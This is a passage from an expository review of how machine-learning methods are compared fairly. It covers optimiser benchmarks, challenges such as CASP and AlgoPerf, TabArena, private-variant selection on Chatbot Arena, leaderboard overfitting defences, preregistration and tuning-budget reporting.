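| Learning rates for the larger models | Mostly 0.004 to 0.008 | 0.001 to 0.002 |
| Muon against MARS | Muon better | MARS better |
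| Soap against AdamW in longer training | Soap's lead grows | AdamW overtakes Soap in the largest models |

One explanation Wen and colleagues offer is batch size, the amount of text processed in each training step. Small batches give noisy gradients, which should favour MARS and AdEMAMix because both average out noise. They trace the difference in batch size to hardware. They had 128 chips, which only large batches could use fully, while Semenov and colleagues seem to have used between one and eight graphics processors for most experiments.

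This explanation fits AdEMAMix better than MARS. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and improved as the batches grew. MARS also beat Muon at training 720-million-parameter models, with batches as large as many of those in the other study.

The other explanation is a difference in tuning. Semenov and colleagues tuned each method on fairly short runs and kept the settings for longer ones. For larger models they started from the settings that had worked on smaller ones and, according to Wen and colleagues, didn't retune every optimiser's learning rate. Wen and colleagues searched more widely at a similar model size and found that higher learning rates worked better. They also tuned a separate learning rate for the parameters that Muon doesn't treat as matrices.

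Some of Semenov and colleagues' results support this explanation. When they tried five learning rates on their smallest model, the better of their two versions of Muon did best at the highest, 0.002, so an even higher rate might have worked better. MARS did about equally well at all five. A learning rate that was too low would therefore have hurt Muon much more than MARS. Repeating the 720-million-parameter comparison with higher learning rates would test the explanation.

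Semenov and colleagues also showed that such settings can reverse a result. They compared Soap with AdamW in a setup close to the one in the paper that introduced Soap. Soap won with that paper's choices, which included weak weight decay and a learning rate that fell only to a tenth of its peak. AdamW won when they strengthened the weight decay, let the learning rate fall to a hundredth of its peak and removed an extra term from the loss.

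Sophia became unstable in long runs with small batches, even at lower learning rates, so the study left it out of that part of the comparison. The intention-to-treat principle would require stricter handling of this failure. The study reported the exclusion openly, but a reader who sees only the ranking would not learn that Sophia had in effect come last.

Despite their disagreement, both teams found that weight decay matters, that the learning rate should fall to a very low value by the end of training, and that MARS can beat AdamW. Because these findings held across different batch sizes, data and tuning, they are more likely to hold elsewhere. For choosing between Muon and MARS, the better guide is the study whose batch size and tuning effort are closer to the user's own.

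#### The authors' own methods

Neither team was neutral in the strict sense. Matteo Pagliardini, one of the three people who wrote the benchmark that AdEMAMix won, had also co-introduced AdEMAMix. *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier, 2024) reported that a model trained with AdEMAMix on 101 billion tokens performed about as well as one trained with AdamW on 197 billion. The other benchmark had four authors, three of whom had co-written *Sophia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). Their benchmark results did not support the speedup claimed in *Sophia*.

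The authors' stakes make the result against Sophia more convincing and the result for AdEMAMix less convincing. This doesn't mean that Semenov and colleagues favoured AdEMAMix, which may be the best of the methods they tested. But Pagliardini's experience would have helped them set it up well, an advantage the other methods lacked. Their comparison of MARS with Muon is less open to this doubt, because none of the three authors had introduced either method.

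### Evaluators who become inventors

Researchers can also acquire a stake after publishing a comparison. Rappoport and Shamir introduced NEMO a year after their comparison of existing methods. Similarly, Wen, Ma and Liang, three of the optimiser study's four authors, introduced Hyperball with Dang and Lyu in 2026.

Developing a new method is a natural step after a benchmark, because people who have just tested a dozen methods know well where they fall short. Wen and colleagues developed Hyperball in response to their finding that Muon's advantage shrinks in larger models, then tested it in the setting of their earlier benchmark. They could hardly have fitted that setting to Hyperball, because they had designed it for other methods. But they knew the benchmark's results in detail while developing Hyperball, so they could have fitted the method to the setting, even unintentionally.

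Their standards for tuning also varied with the compute required. In the first study, they warned that choosing hyperparameters by hand would probably produce an arbitrary ranking. In the sequel, they chose the settings by hand for both runs in a comparison where Muon with Hyperball reached a lower loss than AdamW in a model with 8 billion parameters. They disclose this, and a full search at that size would have taken a great deal of compute, but the result is weak evidence by their own earlier standard.

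Inventing a method after publishing a benchmark doesn't invalidate the benchmark, but readers may wonder whether the team already had a method in mind. A team that plans to introduce one has some reason to find the existing methods disappointing. It could address this doubt by stating in the benchmark paper whether it is working on its own method. Lange and colleagues want journals to require statements of neutrality, which could include such plans. The new method, like any other, should be tested by people who didn't invent it.

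### Is there a best method?

Most comparisons try to establish which method is best for a given set of data sets. Strobl and Leisch argued in 2024, in an article that Lange and colleagues discuss, that the question itself may be a mistake because it rests on unwarranted assumptions. One difficulty is that nobody can say exactly which population of data sets the answer should apply to.

A small example shows why this matters. Suppose the tree's error rate is 4 points lower than that of nearest neighbours on large data sets and 2 points higher on small ones. If a share *p* of the data sets is large, the tree's average advantage is

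4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 2 points.

The tree wins overall if more than a third of the data sets are large, and otherwise nearest neighbours wins. The overall winner depends on the mix of data sets, and the team may have just used whatever a public collection contained. Using more data sets from the same collection would make the average more precise but no more relevant to a particular user. A hospital with only small data sets should choose nearest neighbours even if the tree has the better average.

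Van Mechelen, Leisch and colleagues had made a related point about clustering. Different criteria can favour different groupings of the same data, so no method can be best on all data sets and all criteria. They consider overall rankings a useful summary, but want researchers to say how they averaged the results and where the ranking changes. Ideally, a study would end with a decision rule for choosing a method based on the kind of data, much as doctors try to match treatments to types of patient.

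Lange and colleagues reply that confirmatory research is worthwhile even though generalising is difficult. Medical researchers often have no strong theory of why a drug works, but they can still test it usefully in a large trial because earlier phases have shown what to test and in whom. Similarly, a team can limit its hypothesis to a stated kind of data, such as tumour data sets with fewer than 200 patients. Such a hypothesis doesn't claim that one method is best in general, so the two positions are similar. But someone still has to choose the kinds of data, and a method's users may disagree about which ones matter.

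Conditional answers also require more data sets. Suppose the team splits its data sets into two equal groups to test whether the tree's advantage differs between them. The difference between the two group means has twice the standard error of the overall mean, so detecting a 2-point difference between the groups takes four times as many data sets as detecting an overall difference of the same size, 196 instead of 49. Most teams will not find that many, so they can test the average difference, but their findings about where it holds will only be exploratory.

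## Challenges, leaderboards and comparisons by several groups

A single team rarely has the data sets, computing time and expertise to compare many methods well. Several groups can share the work and divide it so that inventors run their own methods but don't score them. In a challenge, organisers set the task and keep the test answers secret, each group runs or submits its own method, and the organisers or a third party score the results. The inventors of the classification tree would receive the test patients' measurements but not their diagnoses, and would learn their error rate only after submitting their predictions.

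### CASP and DREAM

Biologists have run the best-known challenge of this kind, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in the laboratory can take months or years. The CASP organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose shapes are still unpublished, and release only the order of the amino acids. Groups then have a few days or weeks to submit predicted shapes. Assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results without knowing which group made which prediction.

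Under these rules, no group can pick favourable proteins, switch metrics after a bad result, or try 20 versions against the answers. Groups that do badly stay in the results table. This helps explain why biologists so quickly accepted the 2020 result of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's prediction program. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, far above any other group's. If the company had reported the same figure for proteins it had chosen itself, other researchers would have wanted to check it first.

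Gustavo Stolovitzky, one of the three people who described the self-assessment trap in 2011, had helped found a similar series for systems biology, the DREAM challenges, in 2006. In one challenge, the task was to work out which genes regulate which others. Marbach and colleagues reported in 2012 that none of the more than 30 methods was best on every data set, while a combination of all their predictions did well on all of them. Another challenge concerned breast-cancer screening. Because the X-ray images were confidential, entrants submitted their programs to be run on the data and never saw the test images. Schaffter and colleagues reported in 2020 that no single program matched the radiologists on either the American images or a second set from Sweden, a result that inventors would have had little reason to publish in their own papers.

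Some biases remain. A team's score depends on its computers, training data and skill as well as its method, so a win by a team using trees may be only weak evidence for trees. Entrants know their own methods well, but there may be no specialist to enter an old method like nearest neighbours, so it may be badly tuned or left out. The organisers still choose the task and the metric, and their choice may suit one kind of method. By the best-of-*n* formula, the top score among many equally good entries will also tend to be too high through luck.

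### AlgoPerf

Training algorithms are harder to test this way because results depend heavily on tuning and hardware. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues introduced the AlgoPerf benchmark in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), hoping to end a "cycle of hype and abandonment" around new optimisers. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first AlgoPerf competition, which drew 18 submissions from ten teams.

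The organisers fixed eight tasks, called workloads, such as translating text or reconstructing MRI scans. Each had a data set, a network, a target score on validation data and a time limit. All runs used the same type of machine, with eight graphics processors. Entrants controlled the batch size, the order of the training data and how the algorithm updated the network. Only the batch size could differ between tasks.

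There were two sets of tuning rules. Under the first, entrants supplied either a range of hyperparameter values or a list of five settings for all tasks. The organisers tried five settings per task and counted the one that reached the target fastest. They repeated this five times with new random seeds and took the median time. Under the second, "self-tuning" rules, an algorithm got one run with three times the time limit, and any time it spent trying settings counted as training time. Both sets of rules treat the recommended settings as part of the method, so an algorithm whose inventors can't say how to tune it scores badly, much as it would work badly for a user.

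#### How the score works

If an entry takes *τ* times as long as the fastest entry on a task, it earns

(4 − *τ*)/3 points,

and nothing if *τ* exceeds 4 or it misses the target. The final score is the mean over all tasks. (This equals the area under what the organisers call a performance profile, a curve showing on what share of tasks an entry comes within each multiple of the fastest time.) Under the first set of rules the winner was Distributed Shampoo, entered by a team from Meta. Its score follows from the published running times:

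| Task | Fastest entry (share of time limit) | Distributed Shampoo (share of time limit) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on adverts | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Reconstructing MRI scans | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Classifying images, ResNet-50 network | 0.97 | Target missed | 0 |
| Classifying images, vision transformer | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Recognising speech, Conformer | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
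| Recognising speech, DeepSpeech | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Translating text | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Mean | | | 0.78 |

Distributed Shampoo won because it was reliable, although it was fastest on only two tasks. On average it needed 28% less time than the baseline, a tuned relative of AdamW. Like Muon and Soap, it is a matrix-based method, and Wen and colleagues note that the competition's results, like those of their study, favour such methods.

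The runner-up, Schedule-Free AdamW, was almost as fast, saving 26.6%, but scored only about 0.71. The organisers had added modified versions of some of the eight tasks, drawn after submissions closed, to discourage entrants from fitting their algorithms to the tasks. An entry that failed a modified version also lost its points for the original. Schedule-Free AdamW lost its points for the molecule task because a third entry trained the modified network more than four times as fast. With those points it would have scored about 0.77, so the third entry's speed accounts for most of the gap between first and second place.

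The top rankings were otherwise fairly stable. When Kasimbeg and colleagues removed each task in turn, the winners changed in only one case. Under the self-tuning rules, a version of Schedule-Free AdamW won and was the only entry to beat the baseline, using 8% less training time. No entry reached every target under either set of rules.

Measuring time fairly took a lot of engineering. Entrants could use either JAX or PyTorch as their software framework, and the speed gap between the two could reach 60% without modern features and good practice, more than twice the winner's advantage. The organisers reduced most of the gaps to 12% or less.

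#### The 2026 results

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* presents a second round with newer hardware and a ninth task, training a language model. It covers 13 self-tuning entries, each with one fixed group of settings for all tasks. Schedule-Free AdamW won again, reaching six of the nine targets. The organisers also recalculated the ranking with every target made 10% easier:

| Entry | Rank | Rank with easier targets |
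|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW, new version (PyTorch) | 1 | 3 |
| AdEMAMix with a very long warm-up (PyTorch) | 2 | 7 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW, new version (JAX) | 5 | 1 |
| Muon (PyTorch) | 6 | 4 |
| Muon (JAX) | 10 | 9 |
| AdEMAMix (PyTorch) | 12 | 2 |

The second-placed entry was called AdEMAMix but behaved like a well-tuned AdamW, because its distinctive component takes effect gradually over 500,000 training steps and the runs were planned for at most about 113,000. The entry that really used the component came twelfth, but it rose to second with the easier targets because it had narrowly missed several of the original ones. The two versions of Muon also differed, mostly because of their settings. A leaderboard ranks implementations, so readers who assume that each result reflects the named method can draw the wrong conclusion about it.

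The organisers then tried 100 settings for each of four algorithms. With one setting for all tasks, NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, did best, with a mean speed score of 0.99 against Muon's 0.93. With a separate setting for each task, Muon led by 1.97 to 1.51. A single ranking would therefore hide the fact that the better choice depends on whether the user can tune the settings for each task.

### Comparisons that stay open

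A competition's results start to become outdated when it closes, so some groups maintain "living" benchmarks to which anyone can add methods. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) started one, *TabArena*, for tabular data, like that in the tumour example. They checked 1,053 data sets by hand and kept 51. Many of the others were duplicates, had nothing to do with a real prediction task, or came from another kind of data, such as images.

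The maintainers first ran 16 methods. They tested most of these with the default setting and 200 random ones, drawn from ranges they had agreed with the methods' authors where possible. They chose the best setting by eightfold cross-validation on the training data. They also tested ensembles, which combine several settings of the same method. The runs took about 15 years of computing time in total.

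TabArena ranks methods by Elo ratings, which come from chess. A lead of 400 points means a method should win ten comparisons for every one it loses. In the first ranking, CatBoost, which builds many decision trees one after another, led when each method used a single tuned setting. When each method combined several settings in an ensemble, a neural network called TabM led and CatBoost fell to fourth. Benchmarks that left out ensembles had therefore underrated some neural networks.

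The order soon changed. Foundation models for tables are networks trained in advance on many tables, so that they can make predictions for a new one without further training. In 2025 some of them could handle only small data sets, and one of these models, TabPFNv2, did best on such data. In a TabArena ranking in *Thinking in Depth* (2026), foundation models hold the first eight places, and TabM with tuning and an ensemble is eleventh.

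Many of these later rankings come from papers that introduce one of the ranked models. *TabPFN-3* (2026) put the TabPFN-3 family first on TabArena in May, and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) put the successor model first in September. The inventors still have a stake, but they can no longer choose the data sets or run the competing methods badly, because TabArena supplies the data and finished results for those methods. Some papers now rank other methods above their own. *Thinking in Depth* ranks its method third, and *TabAbax* (2026) places its model behind several others. Older surveys of papers introducing new methods found almost no such results.

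Elo ratings from different papers, however, are not directly comparable. *Thinking in Depth* gives the model EXAONE-Tabular 1,850 points and *TabPFN-3.5* gives it 1,747, though both papers used the same 51 data sets. A method's rating depends on which other methods are included in the comparison, so only differences within one table mean much.

TabArena's data sets are public, answers included, so developers can test against them as often as they like, which makes a new collection a useful check. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduces BeyondArena, with 142 data sets, including very large ones and "grouped" ones, where, for example, the test patients come from hospitals that are not in the training data. The foundation models of the time did well on data sets of up to 100,000 rows but did worse than tuned older methods on larger and grouped data. Their early lead on TabArena was therefore real, but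 it held for fewer kinds of data than the ranking suggested. *TabAbax* reports that by October, newer foundation models were ahead of the tuned older methods in the overall BeyondArena ranking too.

#### Simulations and published results

Bartoš and colleagues proposed something similar for simulations. In their living synthetic benchmarks, the people who write the simulations need not be the people who invent the methods. Each new method runs on all the stored simulations, and all the stored methods run on each new simulation. This would supply the comparison of B with C that is missing from their example of three successive papers. They built a prototype for methods that correct for publication bias. Inventors could still tune a method to the stored simulations, which are public, but each new simulation from another group would test it afresh.

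Ritzert's graph-learning leaderboard collects published results instead of running the methods itself. Collecting results this way had earlier revealed how often papers report weak results for competing methods. A language model first screens each paper's title and abstract for relevance. It then matches tables to data sets and copies the results, skipping those from unusual test conditions. Processing the whole collection takes about three days on two graphics processors. When Ritzert gave one large table to six language models, all the numbers they copied were correct, but three models left out rows that they seem to have misclassified as side experiments.

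An author can look up competing methods on the leaderboard before submitting a paper, and a referee can do the same when reviewing it. Most of the results it collects come from the methods' inventors, and collecting them doesn't remove the bias. It also covers only papers with public source files, which make up about 80% of papers at the three largest machine-learning conferences. The leaderboard is therefore more useful for spotting weak baselines than for ranking methods.

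### Learning the test answers from the scores

Leaderboard scores can leak the hidden answers. Suppose a test set has 10,000 cases with yes-or-no answers, and a leaderboard shows the exact score of every submission. An entrant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. By chance, some score slightly above 50% and some slightly below. The entrant reverses all the answers in the lists below 50%, which raises the average score to about 50.4%, and then takes a majority vote of the 1,000 lists on each case. The small advantages add up, and the vote scores about 60%. On new cases it would score 50%. With *k* submissions and *n* test cases, the false gain grows roughly as √(*k*/*n*).

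Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described this attack and a defence against it in *The Ladder* (2015). Their leaderboard shows entrants only their best score so far. The score changes only if a new submission beats it by more than a fixed step, such as one percentage point, and the leaderboard then rounds the new score to the nearest step. Nearly all the random lists now produce the same result, "no improvement", so the attacker can't tell which ones were lucky.

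Honest entrants learn less too, which is why the method works. With steps of one point, a score can improve at most 100 times, however many submissions there are. The number of possible histories of feedback is therefore small enough for Blum and Hardt to bound the error over all of them. The REUSE rule for AI agents, described earlier, relies on a similar count. The bound for the Ladder is proportional to

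(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3).

Leaving out the constant, this is about 12 percentage points for 1,000 submissions and 10,000 cases. That bound is far too loose to settle a close contest, but it rises only to about 13 points for a million submissions. As a simpler defence, Kaggle, the largest competition site, limits daily submissions and bases the final ranking on a second part of the test data, whose scores entrants see only at the end.

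#### Did rankings hold on new data?

In the 2010s, researchers reused a few public test sets for years, and many expected the reported progress to be partly false. In 2019, Recht and colleagues tested this by collecting new images for ImageNet, the standard test of image classification, in the same way as the originals. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. Engstrom and colleagues found in 2020 that most of the fall came from a statistical bias in how the new images had been selected. Correcting for it left 3.6 of 11.7 points unexplained. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and final rankings of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

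A determined entrant could carry out the attack with random guesses, but these studies suggest that few did. Entrants mostly submitted sensible models that resembled one another, and this similarity weakens selection, as the earlier formula for correlated versions implies.

Conditions have changed since then. Language models learn from text collected across the internet, which may include the test questions. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote new school arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular public test. Several families of models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little sign of a drop. An AI agent can also make thousands of attempts, whereas human competitors have limited patience. The older results are good evidence about human competitors but weaker evidence about today's benchmarks.

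### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Selection can also happen before a score becomes public. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings on an Elo-like scale. Because visitors bring new questions every day, developers can't memorise a fixed test.

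In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million votes on 243 models. They found that Arena let developers test several unnamed variants at once and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 variants on the main leaderboard leading up to the release of its Llama 4 models, and Google had ten in the first three months of 2025. Academic laboratories had none. Singh and colleagues concluded that a few preferred companies could inflate their ratings.

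To measure the gain, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies received 1,052 and 1,069 points, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two variants that had performed almost equally in the researchers' own tests. These received 1,059 and 1,097 points, with nine models in between.

Arena replied, correctly, that the two copies' uncertainty intervals overlap. Each rating had a margin of about 20 points either way, so a gap of 17 points is unremarkable. It corresponds to winning about 52% of direct comparisons. But a company could exploit chance gaps of this size by publishing the better of two ratings.

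The size of the effect is harder to settle. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. The two figures can't both be right for the same simulation, since more variants can't lower the expected maximum. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen freely. By Arena's own analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each adds only about 11 points, and the gain disappears as new votes arrive.

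The best-of-*n* formula supports that figure for identical models. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 copies would gain about 14 points. But if the variants differed and their true ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 would be about 40 points better than the average, and new votes would not remove that lead. Arena regards this as a benefit, because the site helps developers find their best model. That is a fair answer for users who can get the same model, but the contest is still unequal, because a company with 27 variants can fit its model to the voters' taste far more closely than a laboratory with one.

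#### Who receives the votes

Developers can also train their models on the visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In their experiment, a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data in the training mixture to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of it. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and that a language model judges the answers, so the gain on Arena itself is unknown.

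The two sides also seemed to disagree about how often open models appear on the site, largely because they defined "open" differently. Arena put the share of open models at 40.9% and disputed a figure of 8.8%. The paper's main estimates are 8.9% for fully open models and 29.7% for models that only publish their weights, or 38.6% together.

#### What changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, limit private variants (for instance to three at a time), and make clear which models it retires. They had counted 205 models that had almost disappeared from the voting without notice, while the official list had 47. In *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, Arena promises a public list of retired models. A privately tested model's rating stays marked as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after its release.

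The policy still lets a developer test several private variants, with no fixed limit, and their results are shared only with the developer. New votes correct well for lucky scores but not for the advantage of choosing among many different variants, and outsiders still can't see how many there were. CASP also lets a group submit several predictions for a protein, but the group has to name its first choice before anyone knows the answer.

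### Costs and conflicts of interest

Large comparisons are expensive, and the people most willing to pay for them often have their own method among those compared. The first AlgoPerf competition took about 49,000 hours on eight-processor machines, or more than five years on a single machine. BeyondArena cost about $50,000 in computing. CASP depended on public grants, and *Science* reported in 2025 that it was close to ending because its funding from the US National Institutes of Health was running out.

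Google employs several of AlgoPerf's organisers and supported the second round with computing credits. A Google team including the organisers George Dahl and Priya Kasimbeg entered the first competition, and its best entry came third. Mike Rabbat of Meta was on the winning team and co-wrote the paper on the results. Two of the eleven people who wrote up the second round's results, Alice Yang and Ahmed Khaled, had helped invent the winner, Schedule-Free AdamW.

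Before that round, the organisers had changed the rules to give entrants more control over batch normalisation, a common network component that had caused trouble for Schedule-Free AdamW. The new version that won uses this control. The old version came third, behind the entry that was in effect AdamW. The change was technically justified, because the old rules had forced the algorithm to depart from its published form. Still, only inventors who take part in an organiser's discussions can get such a problem fixed.

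TabArena has four maintainers, and *Beyond IID* discloses their interests. Lennart Purucker co-developed several TabPFN models, David Holzmüller co-developed RealMLP and TabICL, and Nick Erickson maintains AutoGluon, which TabArena uses as a reference. Purucker and Erickson are also affiliated with Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN. Yet the same paper reports that foundation models, including TabPFN, lose on large and grouped data. Like the finding against Sophia, this result is more convincing because it goes against the authors' interests.

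Arena began as a university project and is now a company that sells evaluations to customers including AI developers. Singh and colleagues also had a stake, since many of them work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site. They began their study after one of these models seemed to come up for votes too rarely. Arena replied that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

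Few people could run such comparisons if everyone with a stake in the results were excluded. Organisers can reduce the influence of their own interests by fixing the rules before entries arrive, keeping the test data from their colleagues and publishing every result. AlgoPerf published the running times of all its entries, so anyone can recalculate its ranking, whereas nobody outside Arena can do this for the private variants.

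## Publication rules that reward fair comparison

Journals and conferences can set rules for ordinary papers, much as the organisers of a challenge decide which choices to leave to entrants. McGreivy and Hakim call for structural reforms of this kind because they doubt that better habits among researchers will be enough while the incentives stay the same. Reformers have tried changing what authors do before they have results, what reviewers ask for, and which papers journals and conferences accept about methods already in print.

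### Registering the plan first

Preregistration lets readers compare a paper with its original plan. In *Preregistering NLP Research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) drafted questions that such a plan should answer for research on language processing. They also argued for registered reports, in which researchers submit their plan to a journal and reviewers judge it before anyone knows the results. If the journal accepts the plan and the researchers follow it, the journal publishes the paper even if the new method loses.

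*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that discussions of preregistration often leave open whether anyone reviews the plan. An unreviewed plan makes it harder to hide unfavourable results within a study, but a journal can still reject the finished paper for being dull. Registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan, also address this publication bias. They let reviewers ask for a stronger competing method before the authors pay for the experiments, which *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) considers especially useful as computing costs rise.

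The best evidence that registered reports have an effect comes from psychology. In 2021 Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. The gap is very large, though some of it may arise because researchers choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt.

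Machine learning has no comparable body of registered reports. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) cites two workshops, at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021, whose organisers presented preregistration as an alternative publication model. Authors submitted proposals without results, and reviewers judged the idea and the planned experiments. Reviewers for the main NeurIPS track still judge finished papers. Two workshops are a poor test of the model because the researchers who volunteer for them are probably more willing than most to publish a failure.

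### A preregistered oversampling study

Among the 69 studies proposing a method in the SMOTE audit, the only one to report no advantage over simple alternatives was also the only one registered in advance. *Certified Interpolation Oversampling* (Yadav and Vijay, 2025) introduced CISO, which creates artificial cases of the rare class as SMOTE does but tends to start from cases far from the common class. For some starting cases, it can guarantee that the artificial cases stay a safe distance from the common class. If a starting case is at distance *c* from the nearest common case and the rare neighbours used are all within distance *r* of it, every artificial case made from it will be at least *c* − *r* from any common case.

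Yadav and Vijay fixed the data sets, competing methods, metrics and statistical tests before running the evaluation. They also wrote down four questions and what would count as success for each. The main comparison used 37 data sets and four classifiers.

| Question | Criterion for success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does CISO improve predictions? | Better average rank than every standard SMOTE-type competitor with at least three classifiers, and a significant lead over SMOTE | Better rank with one classifier, no significant lead over SMOTE with any |
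| Does each component help? | Predictions get significantly worse without it | No significant effect of any component |
| Does the share of starting cases with a guarantee predict where CISO beats SMOTE? | Significantly larger lead where the share is small | No significant relationship |
| Are the artificial cases realistic? | Significantly closer to unseen rare cases than those of at least three of four other methods | Significantly closer than none of the four, significantly further than two |

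CISO failed on all four. It also did not differ significantly from class weighting (which makes errors on rare cases count for more), duplicating rare cases, or leaving the data unchanged.

With more freedom over what to report, a paper could have presented the same results as a success. CISO had the second-best average rank of eleven methods with gradient boosting. It was compared with ten competing methods on each of four classifiers, and four of these 40 comparisons showed a significant difference, all in CISO's favour. Three of the four were against Safe-Level-SMOTE. A paper that used only gradient boosting and treated Safe-Level-SMOTE as the main competitor could have reported a significant win.

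The plan did not control how Yadav and Vijay presented the results. They report all four failures in the body of the paper but none in the abstract, which highlights the second place, the absence of crashes and the guarantee. The abstract also describes CISO as "statistically equivalent" to SMOTE, but their tests only failed to find a difference, which is weaker than showing that any difference is too small to matter. The guarantee also covered less than a reader might expect, about 4% of the starting cases on the median data set and none on 13 of the 37.

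#### Why one case cannot show cause

Registration may have made the difference. If it had no effect, the chance that the one study of 69 reporting no advantage would also be the only registered one is 1/69, or about 1.4%. Coincidence is therefore a fairly poor explanation, though anyone who searches an audit for striking patterns will find some by chance.

More importantly, this study differed from the others in more than registration. Intharah and colleagues note that it was the only one in their audit to include plain class weighting as a competing method. If the other inventors had included it, some of them might have found no advantage either. Yadav and Vijay also knew of earlier work, which they cite, that had found little benefit from elaborate oversampling. And researchers willing to publish a disappointing result may be more likely to register a plan. Separating these explanations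 would require many registered and unregistered studies of similar methods, ideally with registration assigned at random. The study is also a preprint, so it doesn't show that a journal would have accepted the result.

### What a fixed plan leaves open

Authors can also plan a design that favours their own method. The inventors of the classification tree may know from earlier work that trees do well on large data sets. They could register a comparison on twenty large data sets, follow the plan exactly and honestly report that trees won, even though that result would not hold on small data sets.

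Yadav and Vijay's plan gave CISO an advantage of this kind. They chose its settings from 90 combinations, using five data sets kept out of the evaluation, while the competing methods ran on default settings apart from a shared number of neighbours. They call this arrangement symmetrical because they tuned no method to the evaluation data, but CISO still received more tuning. The advantage was probably small, since even the most influential setting changed the average score by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the advantage favoured CISO, the finding that it had no lead over SMOTE is more convincing.

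Reviewers of a registered report could have objected to the default settings before the authors ran the comparison. However, they can't easily tell whether authors had already run it before registering the plan. Lange and colleagues therefore want plans to include a timeline of any preliminary analyses, but readers have to trust that the timeline is complete.

Another objection is that nobody can plan the development of a method, because each experiment suggests the next. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) considers it impractical for this reason to copy the preregistration practice of epidemiology. It suggests alternatives such as regularly releasing new data or changing the official division into training and test cases. However, authors can develop a method freely, freeze it, and register only the final test on data they have not used, which is largely what Yadav and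 Vijay did. They give up some data and the freedom to make further improvements after seeing the test results, and the second loss may be harder to accept.

### Review criteria without a winner

Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle opened the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) in March 2022 (*TMLR is now accepting submissions*, 2022), and it has changed what reviewers ask of a finished paper. Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers judge whether convincing evidence supports the claims and whether the findings, clearly presented, would interest some of the journal's readers. They may not reject a paper because its method isn't novel enough or doesn't achieve a new best score. If they are unsure whether anyone would be interested, they should assume that someone would. Editors can mark papers they consider especially important as "Featured" or "Outstanding", so a judgement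 of importance no longer decides whether a paper is published.

If a claim goes beyond the evidence, authors can run more experiments or narrow the claim. The tree's inventors could publish a paper concluding that trees do about as well as nearest neighbours but run faster. At a conference where papers compete for attention, they would have more reason to keep searching for a data set on which the tree wins.

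*2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) counts 908 papers published that year, up from 550 in 2023, and about 150 submissions a month. These numbers show that such criteria can sustain a large journal, but they don't measure whether its comparisons are fairer. Authors may still want their method to win because a win attracts users and citations, and reviewers can still miss a badly tuned competing method. To measure an effect, somebody could count how often new methods win in TMLR and at conferences, and how often the same methods win in later papers. Authors who choose TMLR because their method did not win would still distort this comparison.

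### Checklists and tuning budgets

NeurIPS adopted a reproducibility checklist in 2019. Joelle Pineau and colleagues later reported that the share of accepted papers with code had risen from under half to almost three quarters within a year. NeurIPS also introduced a code submission policy in 2019, so the checklist may not account for the whole increase. By 2025, the checklist included questions about how authors had chosen hyperparameters and whether the whole project, including failed experiments, had needed more computing than the paper reported. Authors may answer "no" with a reason, and nothing requires them to give competing methods the same tuning budget as their own.

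One way to report the budget is to show how the result depends on it. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues proposed plotting the expected best score against the number of settings tried. Let *F*(*v*) be the share of tried settings that score at most *v*, and *G*(*v*) the share that score less than *v*. The expected best score among *n* settings drawn at random from those tried is

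Σ *v* [*F*(*v*)ⁿ − *G*(*v*)ⁿ],

summed over the different scores. This is the best-of-*n* formula applied to scores the authors already have, so it needs no further experiments.

Suppose five settings of the tree give accuracies of 80, 82, 83, 85 and 90%, and five settings of nearest neighbours give 84, 85, 85, 86 and 86%. The expected best accuracies are:

| Settings tried | Classification tree | Nearest neighbours |
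|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 88.2% | 85.9% |

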